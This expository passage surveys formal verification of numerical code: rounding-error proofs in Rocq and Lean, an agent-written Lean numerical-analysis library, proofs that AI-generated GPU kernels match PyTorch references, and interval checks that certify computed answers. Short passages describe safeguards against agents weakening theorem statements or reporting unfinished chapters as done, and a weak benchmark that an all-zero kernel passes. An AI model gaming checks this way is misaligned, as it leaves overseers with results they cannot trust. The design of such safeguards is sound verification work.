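The proof so far covers only formulas. To connect them to the C program, Kellison and Appel wrote a floating-point model, a short mathematical function that does the same single-precision operations as the program in the same order. The rounding bound is a theorem about this model. They then used the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a system for proving facts about C programs inside Rocq, to show that the program leaves exactly the model's numbers in memory. For this they mainly had to supply a loop invariant of the kind Turing proposed in 1949, which states that after n passes, memory holds the model's nth pair. The proofs for 21 lines of C take 47 lines and require almost no knowledge of floating-point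 arithmetic.

The theorem assumes the formal rules of C and of IEEE 754. It would not cover the compiled program if the compiler merged a multiplication and an addition into one rounded step, because the model rounds after each operation. It also holds only for this equation, step length and starting point. Kellison and Appel expect that handling another equation or method would take substantial effort, although they think much of the work could be automated.

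### Other proofs by people

Most floating-point proofs in Rocq build on Flocq, a library of theorems about rounding in number formats of any base and precision. Fountoulakis and colleagues survey proofs built on such libraries. LAProof, another Rocq library, has error bounds for dot products, matrix-vector products and matrix products, and its rounding model allows for underflow. It also links one routine, for matrices that are mostly zeros, to C code.

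The same group verified the Jacobi method, which solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly solving each equation for one unknown while holding the others fixed. The proof covers the test that ends the loop and a check for overflow, both of which an ordinary error bound on one pass would leave out. They matter because a solver that stops too early or overflows returns a wrong answer even if every pass is accurate.

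The closest precedent for the oscillator proof is work on sound waves in one dimension. *Formal Proof of a Wave Equation Resolution Scheme* (2010) bounded the discretisation error of a standard finite-difference scheme in Rocq, but noted that this bound alone could not guarantee a program implementing the scheme. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011) extended the work to a C program. According to Kellison and Appel, the finished proof combines discretisation and rounding error, as theirs does, but relies on several separate tools. One of these, Frama-C, has not been proved to interpret C correctly, whereas VST has.

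Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, used Isabelle/HOL to verify a solver that computes an enclosure of the true solution as it runs, rather than proving an error bound in advance for one simulation. The enclosure accounts for both discretisation and rounding, and the solver sets its step lengths automatically. Immler used it to certify the computations in Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, behave chaotically. A verified solver of this kind can be reused on other equations without a new error analysis, but computing the enclosures slows every run. The oscillator program avoids this slowdown because its error bound was proved in advance.

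### One function for proving and for running

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, which allows a shortcut. Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs*, describe LeanLJ, a package that computes the energy of a collection of particles. The energy of two particles at distance r is

4ε((σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶),

where ε and σ are now constants that depend on the substance. Lean can prove theorems about real numbers but cannot calculate with them directly, while its floating-point numbers are fast but awkward to reason about. LeanLJ therefore defines each function once, for an unspecified type of number that only has to support operations such as addition, division and rounding. If the type is the real numbers, Lean can prove theorems about the function. If it is floating-point numbers, Lean can run it.

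Among other things, Ugwuanyi and colleagues proved that a faster way of computing the powers gives the same energy as the formula above, that the program's list of particle pairs has the right length, and that a correction for distant particles equals the integral it replaces. The computed energies for systems of 30 to 800 particles matched reference values from the US standards institute NIST to every published digit.

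Theorems like these rule out a missing minus sign or a wrong exponent, but they don't account for rounding. Lean could prove in this style that the textbook quadratic formula is correct for every real b above 2, even though the formula has a 25% error in double precision at b = 10⁸. Ugwuanyi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that rounding errors are typically insignificant in molecular simulations. This may well be true, but it is a judgement about the application that Lean has not checked.

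The gap is harder to dismiss when a program's output depends on comparisons. *LeanBET* (Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique for a program that estimates the surface area of a porous material from measurements of how much gas sticks to it. The program fits a line to every run of consecutive data points, discards the fits that violate certain physical conditions, and selects one of the rest. Near a threshold, rounding could reverse a comparison and make the program select a different fit from the one in the theorem. Ugwuanyi and colleagues consider this unlikely because measurement noise is far larger than rounding error.

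LeanBET agreed with the standard Python program to machine precision on 18 of 19 datasets. On the other dataset, the results differed by 0.03%, and the researchers could not explain it. The discrepancy is harmless for the chemistry, but it is far larger than ordinary rounding error, and theorems about real numbers cannot rule out a rounding problem as the cause. An earlier version of LeanBET interpolated between data points with straight lines, while the Python program used smooth curves. That version also satisfied all the theorems, and only comparing the two programs' results exposed the difference.

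### A numerical analysis library written by agents

Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, has roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas. Fountoulakis and colleagues found only 13 that concern finite precision, conditioning, stability or the convergence of numerical methods. All 13 are in two files, one on an experimental model of floating-point numbers and the other on the trapezoidal rule for integrals. Anyone who wanted to prove an error bound for a solver in Lean had to start almost from nothing.

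AI agents write the Verified Scientific Computing Library (VSCL) under human direction. The version of 9 November 2026 has about 1.7 million nonblank lines of Lean. All its files, including tests, contain 48,122 lines that begin a theorem or lemma, more than a quarter of Mathlib's number. The main source is Higham's *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*, the standard reference on rounding error, and VSCL includes selected material from all 28 chapters. It also draws on the first four chapters of two other textbooks, one on simulating waves and flows and one on high-dimensional probability, with smaller additions from two more books.

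When agents do the writing, the way they work matters more than the size of the result. For each chapter, agents list the mathematical claims, and other agents check the list for omissions. This stops an agent from dropping a hard theorem and reporting the chapter as finished. One agent then states a claim in Lean without trying to prove it. Other agents check separately whether the Lean statement implies the book's claim and whether the book's claim implies the Lean statement. For riskier claims, one agent translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the book, and another compares the translation with the original.

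A proving agent starts work only after this review. It may try any strategy, but it cannot alter the statement or the definitions behind it, add axioms or leave gaps. The statement is fixed in advance because the easiest way to prove a difficult theorem is to weaken it. If the book's claim is false, the agents have to prove a counterexample and then prove a corrected version under a separate name. Lean's checker verifies the proof but not the review, so whether a statement matches the book's meaning still depends on the agents' judgement.

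The theorems build on one another. The error bound for matrix multiplication uses the matrix-vector bound, which uses the dot-product bound, which uses the analysis of sums. Of the 47,890 definitions and theorems written for Higham's book, 74.9% are used by at least one other. Fountoulakis and colleagues also applied the library to a survey of randomised methods for large matrices. Their 35 published proofs use 1,053 of the library's theorems. One of the survey's bounds needed a step that the survey had left out, and the formal version includes it.

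### What the library saves and what proofs cost

To test whether the library helps with new work, Fountoulakis and colleagues took 60 statements from 54 research papers on topics in Higham's book. A coding agent running GPT-6 Sol tried to prove each one three times with VSCL and three times without. All 360 attempts succeeded, but the difference in effort with and without VSCL depended on how many substantial, relevant results the library held.

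| Relevant results in VSCL | Statements | Change in time | Change in tokens | Change in lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | +2.6% | +10.5% | +1.8% |
| One | 20 | −56.8% | −38.8% | −41.7% |
| Two or more | 10 | −61.8% | −56.7% | −59.1% |

(Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and they largely determine the price.)

The small penalty in the top row comes from searching a library that has nothing useful. In the researchers' experience, such statements are the most common kind in the literature, though many are purely algebraic steps. A typical paper would therefore benefit less than the lower rows suggest. Another limitation is that GPT-6 Sol decided which results counted as substantial and relevant, but the agents' actual use of the library shows a similar pattern. Proofs that used more than 15 of its definitions and theorems took 65.7% less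 time on average.

The perfect success rate is perhaps the more striking result. Finding a formal proof is now less of an obstacle for statements at this level. However, the agents received each statement and its definitions in Lean, along with the paper's own proof in ordinary mathematics. The experiment therefore does not show that an agent could take an unfamiliar solver, work out a suitable error bound and prove it without help.

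A research group can now afford this work, but the cost is not negligible. Fountoulakis and colleagues estimate that formalizing selected results from an advanced textbook takes two to three months with an agent such as Codex. They used six subscriptions at $200 a month each, which comes to $2,400 to $3,600 in total. Paying by usage is far more expensive. One 13-hour run cost about $1,300, and a month at that rate would cost about $70,000. The lower estimate therefore depends on subscription prices that may not last.

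Cheaper models may help. In a trial on eleven pages of the probability textbook, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights are public, cost $4.24, compared with an estimated $26.68 for GPT-6.1 Sol. It took two and a half times as long and left one claim unproved. GPT-6.1 Sol proved a version of that claim, but only after the researchers supplied a precise statement. The two models followed different procedures, so the trial was not a controlled comparison. None of these figures includes the time people spent on preparation, supervision and review.

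### From the standard model to real arithmetic

VSCL proves its error bounds in the standard model, which excludes overflow and underflow. To apply these bounds to a real program, someone has to prove that every intermediate result stays within the format's normal range. This is easy for the rewritten quadratic formula with b from 10 to 10¹⁵⁰, since every intermediate result has a magnitude between 10⁻¹⁵⁰ and 10³⁰⁰. A matrix factorisation can require a substantial separate proof.

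In November 2023, Lean had no established library for floating-point arithmetic. When Tekriwal (2023), the Jacobi proof's first author, asked on the Lean community's forum for an equivalent of Flocq, nobody who replied knew of one. Lean now has several such libraries.

*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) defines floating-point arithmetic down to the individual bits, including infinities, NaNs and signed zeros. It covers the IEEE formats, several machine-learning formats of 8 bits or fewer, and user-defined formats. For IEEE-style formats, it proves that if two numbers and their computed sum are finite, the computed sum is the exact sum rounded to the nearest floating-point number. It also proves that this rounding causes a relative error of at most u when the exact result is in the normal range. Together, these theorems let us derive the standard model instead of assuming it,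 and they state the conditions under which it holds. Similar theorems cover subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots.

FloatLib can also run these operations, and Lean has checked a proof that its fast routines return exactly what the definitions require on every input. The proof can't reveal a mistake in the definitions, so George and colleagues compared them with TestFloat, an independent test program. They found no differences in more than 102 million comparisons, although about 96% of those tested one operation, the combined multiply-and-add.

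The remaining problem is that FloatLib is slow, because it does its arithmetic in software. One single-precision addition took 139 nanoseconds in its benchmark, six times as long as in SoftFloat, a well-known unverified software library. A large simulation would have to use the processor's own arithmetic instead. FloatLib has theorems that connect it to Lean's built-in single and double precision for addition, subtraction and square roots, but not yet for multiplication or division, both of which LeanLJ needs. These theorems are about Lean's mathematical description of the processor's arithmetic, so the user still has to trust the compiler and the chip.

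FloatSpec and Tunnell's FP are other new Lean libraries for floating-point arithmetic. FloatSpec translates Flocq. FP, which language models mostly wrote under human direction, has error bounds for sums and dot products in single and double precision. Fountoulakis and colleagues report that FP can also check automatically that a sum or dot product stays in range for all inputs in a given domain, the kind of condition that VSCL's theorems leave open.

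*FLoPS* (Chang, 2026) formalises P3109, a forthcoming IEEE standard for the very short number formats used in machine learning, some of which have only one bit of precision. Some P3109 formats replace a result that is too large with the largest available number. Chang proved that FastTwoSum, a short routine that adds a and b and then computes the rounding error as b − (sum − a), recovers the overflow in this case under any rounding rule. For example, if the largest available number is 240, then 192 + 96 gives 240, and FastTwoSum returns the missing 48. However, established properties of another routine, ExtractScalar, fail in formats with one bit of precision, so an agent that moves a double-precision algorithm to a short format can't assume that the old proof still applies.

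Nobody has yet joined these arithmetic libraries to VSCL's error bounds, and VSCL's bounds are not tied to any running kernel. Fountoulakis and colleagues plan to narrow the gap with an assessment system called VERNA. It would first identify a kernel's operation, algorithm and arithmetic. It would then run the kernel on inputs that tend to break unstable methods, such as nearly rank-deficient matrices, and compute the proved error bound for each input. Finally, it would issue a record of the checks, inputs, hardware, software and results. Their audit of the GPU MODE competitions was a simplified version of the testing step. Even if a kernel passed these tests, proving that it always stays within its error bound would still require reasoning about its code, as Kellison and Appel did for their 21 lines of C.

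## Proving that a generated GPU kernel matches its reference

An agent that writes a faster version of an existing program may not need a new error analysis if it can prove that both programs return the same numbers. Most work of this kind concerns GPU kernels, because PyTorch already contains a trusted version of nearly every operation and the usual tests can be very weak. For example, KernelBench's softmax test uses rows of 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1, so no correct output can exceed about 7 × 10⁻⁶, but the test allows errors of 10⁻⁴. A kernel that fills its output with zeros therefore passes, as Martínez and Sorensen (2026) point out in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*.

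Browne and colleagues replace such tests with a proof that the kernel and its reference agree bit for bit on every input.

### From PyTorch and CUDA to Lean

Each problem starts with a short PyTorch program, which serves as the reference. A fixed translator, without a language model, extracts the program's operations and rebuilds them in Lean, using the library of neural-network operations from *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026). *TorchLean* defines these operations for an unspecified type of number, much as LeanLJ defines particle energies. Browne and colleagues set that type to 32-bit floating-point numbers, including infinities, NaN and signed zeros.

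An agent called the generator then writes a kernel in CUDA, and another fixed translator turns the kernel into a Lean program. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, which makes proofs difficult, so the Lean version runs them one after another. It keeps the kernel's barriers, the points where threads wait for each other. Running the threads in sequence is legitimate only if they don't interfere with each other between barriers. The translation relies on this assumption, which a later check has to confirm.

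The translator also adds the statement to prove, which is that every output element equals the reference's value. It takes this statement from the PyTorch side, so the generator can't weaken it to make the task easier.

The SMT solver cvc5 tries to prove the statement automatically. If it fails, a second agent, the prover, gets 300 seconds to finish the proof in Lean or to find lemmas that help the solver. If the prover concludes that the kernel is wrong, it explains the mismatch to the generator. Lean's checker verifies the prover's work, and an audit rejects any proof that relies on more than Lean's three standard axioms. However, the pipeline accepts the solver's verdicts without checking them, so a bug in cvc5 could let a wrong kernel through.

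VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, checks that a kernel's threads don't interfere with each other. It treats access to each memory location as a permission that threads can split. A thread needs the whole permission to write but only a fraction to read. The fractions never add up to more than the whole, so while one thread can write to a location, no other thread can read or write it. This rules out data races, in which the result depends on which thread reaches the location first. VerCors also proves that every access stays inside its array.

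The generator has to write the annotations that divide these permissions, along with conditions on array sizes and the like. VerCors proves safety only under those conditions. Browne and colleagues tell the generator to make the conditions as weak as is reasonable, but nothing enforces this.

If either check fails, the generator gets the error messages and tries again, for up to five rounds. Rounds in which the translator can't read the kernel don't count toward this limit.

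### Results on thirty problems

Browne and colleagues ran the pipeline on 30 KernelBench problems, once with Claude Opus 5 in both agent roles and once with GPT-5.6 Terra (labelled GPT-5-fast in their tables). "Equal" below means the pipeline proved the sequential version equal to the reference, "safe" means VerCors accepted the kernel, and "both" means the two checks succeeded in the same round.

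| Type of problem | Problems | Opus 5: equal | Safe | Both | Terra: equal | Safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function of each element | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Matrix product | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Matrix product, then a function of each element | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 23 | 22 | 18 | 23 | 11 |

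The "both" columns matter most because, without the safety proof, an equality proof covers only a sequential program, and the GPU may behave differently. Opus 5's result is therefore better described as 22 out of 30 than 30 out of 30.

A correct kernel can still fail verification. Opus 5's first kernel for one matrix product was safe, but VerCors rejected it until the model stated the array sizes and repeated them as loop invariants. The prover also lost time because its library of lemmas starts empty for each problem, so in more than fifty runs it proved again that writing one more output element leaves the earlier ones correct. Browne and colleagues think this extra proof work, more than bad kernels, explains much of Terra's deficit on the more complicated problems. On the simplest problems, though, Terra's kernels were often close to the reference but not bit-identical.

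The success rates don't carry over to KernelBench as a whole, because Browne and colleagues chose problems that their translators could handle. They also ran only one campaign per model, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. (They report that both models passed the safety check on the same 23 problems, but this can't be right, since Terra passed it on six matrix products and Opus 5 on five.) More importantly, they did not try to produce fast kernels, and speed is the usual reason for generating a kernel.

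### Exponentials as opaque symbols

Many of these kernels use functions such as exp, for which correct rounding is optional, partly because nobody can say in advance how many extra digits a given input will need. CUDA's exp has no exact model in Lean, so Browne and colleagues treat it as an opaque symbol. They assume only that exp is some function from floating-point numbers to floating-point numbers, so equal inputs give equal outputs.

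This is enough for the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The kernel and the reference both apply exp to −x, add 1 and take the reciprocal, so their results are equal whatever function exp stands for. The solver proved this without help for both models' kernels.

A proof that treats exp as an opaque function can't use identities such as eᵃeᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ. This is mostly good, because such identities often fail in floating-point arithmetic. For example, the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−x)) equals exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)) over the real numbers. At x = 100 in single precision, the first formula gives 1, but exp(x) overflows in the second, which gives ∞/∞, or NaN.

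The theorem applies to the running program only if PyTorch and the kernel get the same floating-point number from exp for every input. They do if both run on the same GPU and call the same library routine, but they may not if the reference runs on a CPU. The theorem also doesn't show that either program is accurate, because an error in the shared exp would make both wrong.

### Three rejected kernels

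Opus 5 wrote a kernel for a matrix product followed by ReLU. For the ReLU step, the kernel returned 0 if y < 0 and y otherwise. Since −0 < 0 is false, it returned −0 when y was −0, where the reference returns +0. An ordinary test would miss this even if it included the right input, because the two zeros compare as equal. The difference matters only if later code divides by the result or checks its sign.

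Opus 5 later changed the condition to y ≤ 0, which made the kernel match the reference on every input. The pipeline rejected this version too, because it couldn't prove the match. It finally accepted a version that returned positive numbers and NaN unchanged and returned +0 for everything else.

The next rejection is harder to judge. The pipeline rejected all five of Terra's attempts because they handle NaNs differently from the reference. Softmax kernels usually subtract each row's largest number before exponentiating, to avoid overflow. If a row contains a NaN, the reference's maximum is NaN. Terra used CUDA's fmaxf, which ignores a NaN when the other argument is a number, so it finds a maximum of 2 in the row (NaN, 1, 2).

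Browne and colleagues call this a genuine discrepancy. It would be one in a kernel that outputs the maximum itself, because the NaN marking an earlier failure would disappear. In a softmax, however, the NaN should come back. The kernel still computes exp(NaN − 2), adds it to the row's total and divides every element by that total, so the whole row becomes NaN in both programs. The final output was therefore probably right. The proof can't use this argument because it treats exp as opaque, so Lean can't derive that exp(NaN) is NaN. Adding that fact might have been enough to prove the output correct.

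Terra's mistake on ELU was simpler. ELU returns positive numbers unchanged and maps each negative number x to eˣ − 1. Terra called `__expf`, a faster and less accurate exponential, instead of `expf`. The translator gives each function its own symbol, so the pipeline could not prove the results equal, and Terra switched back in the next round. A test with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would probably have accepted the fast version, and many applications could use it safely. The pipeline rejected it because it differed from the reference, without determining how inaccurate it was.

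### Proofs over exact numbers

Other systems ignore rounding and prove that two kernels compute the same formula. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes one called VOLTA, which needs no language model or hand-written annotations. VOLTA reads PTX, the assembly language that NVIDIA's compiler produces, and runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers.

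VOLTA runs the threads in a fixed order and records which ones read or write each memory location between barriers. VOLTA reports a race if two threads use the same location without synchronising and at least one of them writes to it. If there is no race or deadlock, any other order of threads would give the same formulas. Driscoll and colleagues checked the central lemma behind this claim in the proof assistant Agda.

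VOLTA then compares the formulas. For a row of two numbers with maximum m, two ways of computing the first softmax output are

e^(x₁)/(e^(x₁) + e^(x₂)) and e^(x₁ − m)/(e^(x₁ − m) + e^(x₂ − m)).

VOLTA multiplies out the fractions, collects the terms with the same exponent and checks that everything cancels. General formulas with sines and absolute values can defeat any algorithm, as Richardson proved, but these are much simpler. Driscoll and colleagues prove that the method always works for sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials of polynomials. If the exponents differ by more than constants, one exponential eventually outgrows the rest along almost any line through the origin, so the others can't cancel it. The sum is therefore zero everywhere only if every coefficient is zero. (The theorem doesn't cover the maximum itself, but VOLTA has rules for the way softmax uses it.)

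VOLTA proved four AI-written kernels equal to simple references, each in under a minute. One was a convolution that ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's after 13 rounds of optimisation. Claude Code wrote the other three, which multiply matrices. The convolution and one of the matrix kernels used the GPU's special matrix units, so these two were much closer to kernels people would want to use than the ones Browne and colleagues verified.

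VOLTA requires fixed array sizes, and the kernel's branches and memory addresses can't depend on the data, which excludes sorting, for example. It also doesn't support square roots. To save time, it compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes that the others behave the same way. A mistake that affects only the last block, perhaps at the edge of a matrix, could go undetected.

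*Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) describes a tool from Gimlet Labs that checks PyTorch programs and Triton kernels for equivalence. It reduces both programs to formulas for single numbers and passes them to the SMT solver Z3. On KernelBench's easiest level, it proved 16 optimised kernels equivalent to their references and confirmed two bugs that numerical tests had missed. One was a constant truncated to single precision. The resulting error was about a hundredth of a typical tolerance, so whether it counts as a bug depends on the accuracy required. The checker works on kernels without loops.

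*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) gave more of the work to language models. On the 100 problems of the same level, it proved 74 kernels free of races and memory errors but only 14 equal to the reference. In all 14, each thread computes one output element by itself. To prove equality, a fixed translator first turns the PyTorch program into a Rocq definition over integers or real numbers. A model then writes a second definition to represent the kernel, proves the two equal in Rocq, and rewrites the result as an annotation, which VerCors checks against the actual code.

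That last rewriting step is risky, as one of the paper's examples shows. The Rocq proof concerns (x + |x|)/2, a correct formula for ReLU. The printed annotation and kernel omit the brackets, leaving x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for x = 2. VerCors would accept the kernel because the code and the annotation contain the same mistake. It may be a slip in preparing the paper, and Chatterjee and colleagues say they compared the annotations with the Rocq definitions by hand. Browne and colleagues use fixed translators to avoid this kind of error.

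LARK also works in exact arithmetic. People define each GPU operation in Lean once, and the meaning of a new kernel follows from those definitions rather than from a model's interpretation. Agents split the kernel into segments and prove each one. LARK verified 15 of 17 benchmark kernels and nine of ten kernels sampled from widely used software for running language models. It found a new data race in the tenth.

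| System | Arithmetic | How it interprets the kernel | Kernels proved equal to a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browne and colleagues | 32-bit floating point | Fixed translator from CUDA | 22 of 30 selected problems, with safety (Opus 5) |
| VOLTA | Exact | Runs the assembly code on symbols | Four AI-written kernels, among others |
| Gimlet's checker | Exact | Fixed translation to formulas | 16 |
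| ProofWright | Exact | Annotations from a language model | 14 of 100 |
| LARK | Exact | Lean definitions of each operation | 15 of 17, plus 9 of 10 in production use |

### Choosing between the two kinds of equality

Driscoll and colleagues argue that checking floating-point equality would reject many of the best kernels, because they reorder additions. Developers and compilers already treat floating-point values as real numbers when they optimise, so VOLTA does the same.

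Martínez and Sorensen multiplied a matrix by a vector using a textbook kernel that adds about a million products from left to right for each result. KernelBench rejected the kernel because one result differed by 53.5 from PyTorch's. PyTorch adds the products in an unspecified order. The products average about 1/4, so the results should be near 262,000 and the relative difference about 0.02%. (The paper puts the outputs at around 1, which seems to be a mistake.) When they used Kahan summation, which keeps track of the digits lost at each addition, the difference fell to about 0.03.

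The order of additions also causes a problem for bit-exact proofs. Browne and colleagues prove that a kernel matches a Lean reference, which fixes the order of additions in matrix products. PyTorch does not fix that order, so its output may differ from the kernel's even though the theorem holds.

Equality over the real numbers has the opposite weakness, because a usable kernel can be equal to one that fails in floating point. The two softmax formulas above are equal for all real inputs, and VOLTA correctly proves this. But for the row (100, 99) in single precision, the simple one gives NaN and the other gives 0.73. Similarly, (x + |x|)/2 equals ReLU over the reals but overflows to infinity at x = 2 × 10³⁸ in single precision. VOLTA also ignores the effect of converting between number formats. A kernel could round all its inputs to half precision, losing more than half of their digits, and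 VOLTA would still prove it equal to a single-precision reference.

The choice therefore depends on the operation. Bit-exact equality suits ReLU, clamping and copying, because making these kernels fast doesn't require changing how they round. Kernels that add many numbers usually need to add them in a different order. Martínez and Sorensen's results show a similar split. They had agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language with built-in proofs, for all 100 problems in KernelBench's easiest level. Fourteen kernels have proofs of exact floating-point equality. The other 86, including all the matrix products and softmaxes, are proved only to approximate the right real-number formula, with no limit on the error.

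If two programs are proved equal in real-number arithmetic and each has a bound on its rounding error, their results differ by at most the sum of the bounds. For Martínez and Sorensen's sums of about a million products, the dot-product bound is nearly 7% for each program, or about 13% in total, but they measured a difference of 0.02%. This gap supports Driscoll and colleagues' description of such worst-case bounds as uninformative.

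TorchLean would be a natural place to join the two parts, because it can run the same network definition on real numbers, 32-bit floats or intervals. But George and colleagues treat the CUDA kernels it calls as outside code and have not verified them.

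## Certifying the computed answer instead of the program

A proof about a kernel or a solver needs a program that a tool can read and an agent can reason about. A user who only wants the solution of one set of equations doesn't need such a proof. Any program may compute the answer, and a small checker then bounds the answer's error, so only the checker has to be trustworthy. If a solver written by a coding agent produces an inaccurate answer, the checker returns a large bound or none at all, and the user rejects the answer.

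### Linear equations

Suppose a program returns x̂ as the solution of Ax = b, where A is a square matrix. The residual b − Ax̂ is easy to compute, but *A Comparison of Sparse Solvers for Severely Ill-Conditioned Linear Systems* (2024) points out that a small residual guarantees little about the accuracy of x̂ if the condition number of A is large. For example, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution (1, 1). The answer (2, 0) satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001, although both of its numbers are off by 1.

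The remedy is to multiply the residual by an approximate inverse of A, a matrix B for which BA is close to the identity matrix I. Let e = x − x̂ be the unknown error. Since Ae = b − Ax̂,

e = BAe + (I − BA)e = B(b − Ax̂) + (I − BA)e.

Taking norms gives

‖e‖ ≤ ‖B(b − Ax̂)‖ + ‖I − BA‖ ‖e‖.

If ‖I − BA‖ is below 1, the last term can move to the left, and dividing gives

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖B(b − Ax̂)‖ / (1 − ‖I − BA‖).

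The unknown solution no longer appears on the right-hand side. The condition also proves that the equations have exactly one solution, because if Av were zero for some nonzero v, then (I − BA)v would equal v, and the norm of I − BA could not be below 1. Any method can be used to produce B, including the program being checked. A poor B can make the bound loose or unavailable, but not false.

For a worked example, let A have the rows (4, 1) and (2, 3), and let b = (1, 2). A program returns x̂ = (0.11, 0.59), and B has the rows (0.30, −0.09) and (−0.20, 0.41). In the maximum norm, the size of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value, and the size of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. Then

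b − Ax̂ = (1 − 1.03, 2 − 1.99) = (−0.03, 0.01),

B(b − Ax̂) = (−0.0099, 0.0101).

Both rows of I − BA are (−0.02, −0.03), so its norm is 0.05. The error bound is 0.0101/0.95, or about 0.0106. The exact solution is (0.1, 0.6), so the true error is 0.01. By the formula for e, the error is also at least 0.0101/1.05, or about 0.0096, so a user can tell that the bound is fairly tight without knowing the solution.

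The checker also makes rounding errors, so it has to round outward. For example, 0.0101/0.95 is 0.01063…, so a checker that prints four decimals should print 0.0107, not 0.0106. The residual needs the most care because, when the answer is accurate, it is the difference of two nearly equal numbers. For the equation 3x = 1, the double nearest to 1/3 is about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ too small. In ordinary double precision, three times this number rounds to exactly 1, so the computed residual and error bound are both zero, and the bound is false. With interval arithmetic, the residual lies between 0 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the bound becomes about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. INTLAB evaluates the residual with extra accuracy by default. For a random system of 100 equations, its enclosures had a radius of at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ relative to the solution.

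Fountoulakis and colleagues trace this kind of check to Turing, who in 1948 used the residual I − AB to bound the error of a computed inverse B. In the example, I − AB also has norm 0.05. One bound of this type, ‖B‖ ‖I − AB‖/(1 − ‖I − AB‖), shows that the error in B is at most 0.032, and the actual error is 0.01.

They also give a bound on the relative error of x̂,

‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖ ≤ cond(BA) ‖B(b − Ax̂)‖/‖Bb‖,

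where the norm is ordinary Euclidean length and cond(BA) is the condition number of BA. It follows from two facts. The error is (BA)⁻¹ times B(b − Ax̂), and Bb = BAx, so ‖x‖ is at least ‖Bb‖/‖BA‖. In the example the bound is 2.35%, against a true relative error of 2.32%. A checker has to bound cond(BA) and the residual term from above and ‖Bb‖ from below, allowing for rounding in all three. Fountoulakis and colleagues want to build such checkers with formal proofs behind them, but so far this is a goal.

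### Nonlinear equations

Newton's method improves a guess m for a root of f by moving to m − f(m)/f′(m). The interval Newton test replaces the slope at m with an interval f′(X) that contains the slope at every point of an interval X around m:

N(X) = m − f(m)/f′(X).

By the mean value theorem, any root in X also lies in N(X). If N(X) and X don't overlap, X contains no root. If N(X) lies inside X and f′(X) doesn't contain zero, X contains exactly one root. If the two overlap only partly, the test is inconclusive, but any root in X must lie in the overlap.

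For the smaller root of x² + bx + 1 at b = 10⁸, the textbook formula gives −7.45 × 10⁻⁹. If X is the interval from −7.5 × 10⁻⁹ to −7.4 × 10⁻⁹, f is 0.255 at the midpoint and the slope is almost exactly 10⁸, so N(X) is a tiny interval near −1.00 × 10⁻⁸. N(X) lies outside X, which proves the textbook answer wrong. If X instead runs from −1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to −0.9 × 10⁻⁸, N(X) lies well inside it, which proves that X contains one root and locates that root far more precisely than X did.

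Repeating the step narrows the interval quickly. INTLAB's demonstration computes √2 as a root of x² − 2, starting from the interval [1.4, 1.7]. At the midpoint, 1.55, the function equals 0.4025, and its slope over the interval lies in [2.8, 3.4], so the first step gives [1.406, 1.432]. After four steps, the interval's width is two units in the last place.

With several unknowns, f′(X) becomes a matrix of intervals, which is awkward to divide by. The Krawczyk test avoids the division by using an approximate inverse Y, just as the linear bound uses B:

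K(X) = m − YF(m) + (I − YF′(X))(X − m).

Here F is the list of functions that should all be zero, and X is a box with one interval for each unknown. If K(X) lies strictly inside X, the box contains exactly one solution. This is because the Newton-like step x − YF(x) leaves a solution unchanged, and strict inclusion means the step maps the box into itself and pulls its points together. *Gaussian Belief Propagation and Periodic Jacobi Matrices on Trees* (2026) notes that Y may be any floating-point matrix, so it too can come from an untrusted program.

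For linear equations, the Krawczyk test reduces to the earlier bound. In the worked example, a box X that extends 0.011 from x̂ in each direction passes the test, because K(X) extends at most 0.0101 + 0.05 × 0.011 = 0.01065 from x̂. If the box extends only 0.0105, K(X) reaches 0.010625, which is outside the box, so the test fails even though the box contains the solution. *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (2025) warns of such failures near a true solution. They become more common when the interval evaluation of F is loose.

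Krawczyk published his operator in 1969 as an interval version of Newton's method. According to *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (2020), Ramon Moore recognised in 1977 that it could certify solutions. *Certified surface approximations using the interval Krawczyk test* (2026) extends the test from isolated solutions to surfaces of solutions.

A recent example is the moving sofa problem. The largest explicit sofa known, which Joseph Gerver constructed in 1992, depends on constants that solve a system of equations with sines and cosines. Decimals from a root-finder don't prove that an exact solution exists. *Certified Geometry and Admissible Motion of Gerver's Sofa* (Trela, 2026) first reduces the nonlinear part to four equations in four unknowns. The starting box was at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ wide in each direction, and the Krawczyk test returned a box inside it that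 was more than a billion times narrower. Because this doesn't check the reduction itself, Trela also ran the test on the original 22 equations, and the resulting box was less than 1% as wide as its starting box. The checker uses exact fractions throughout, with no floating-point arithmetic.

### Differential equations

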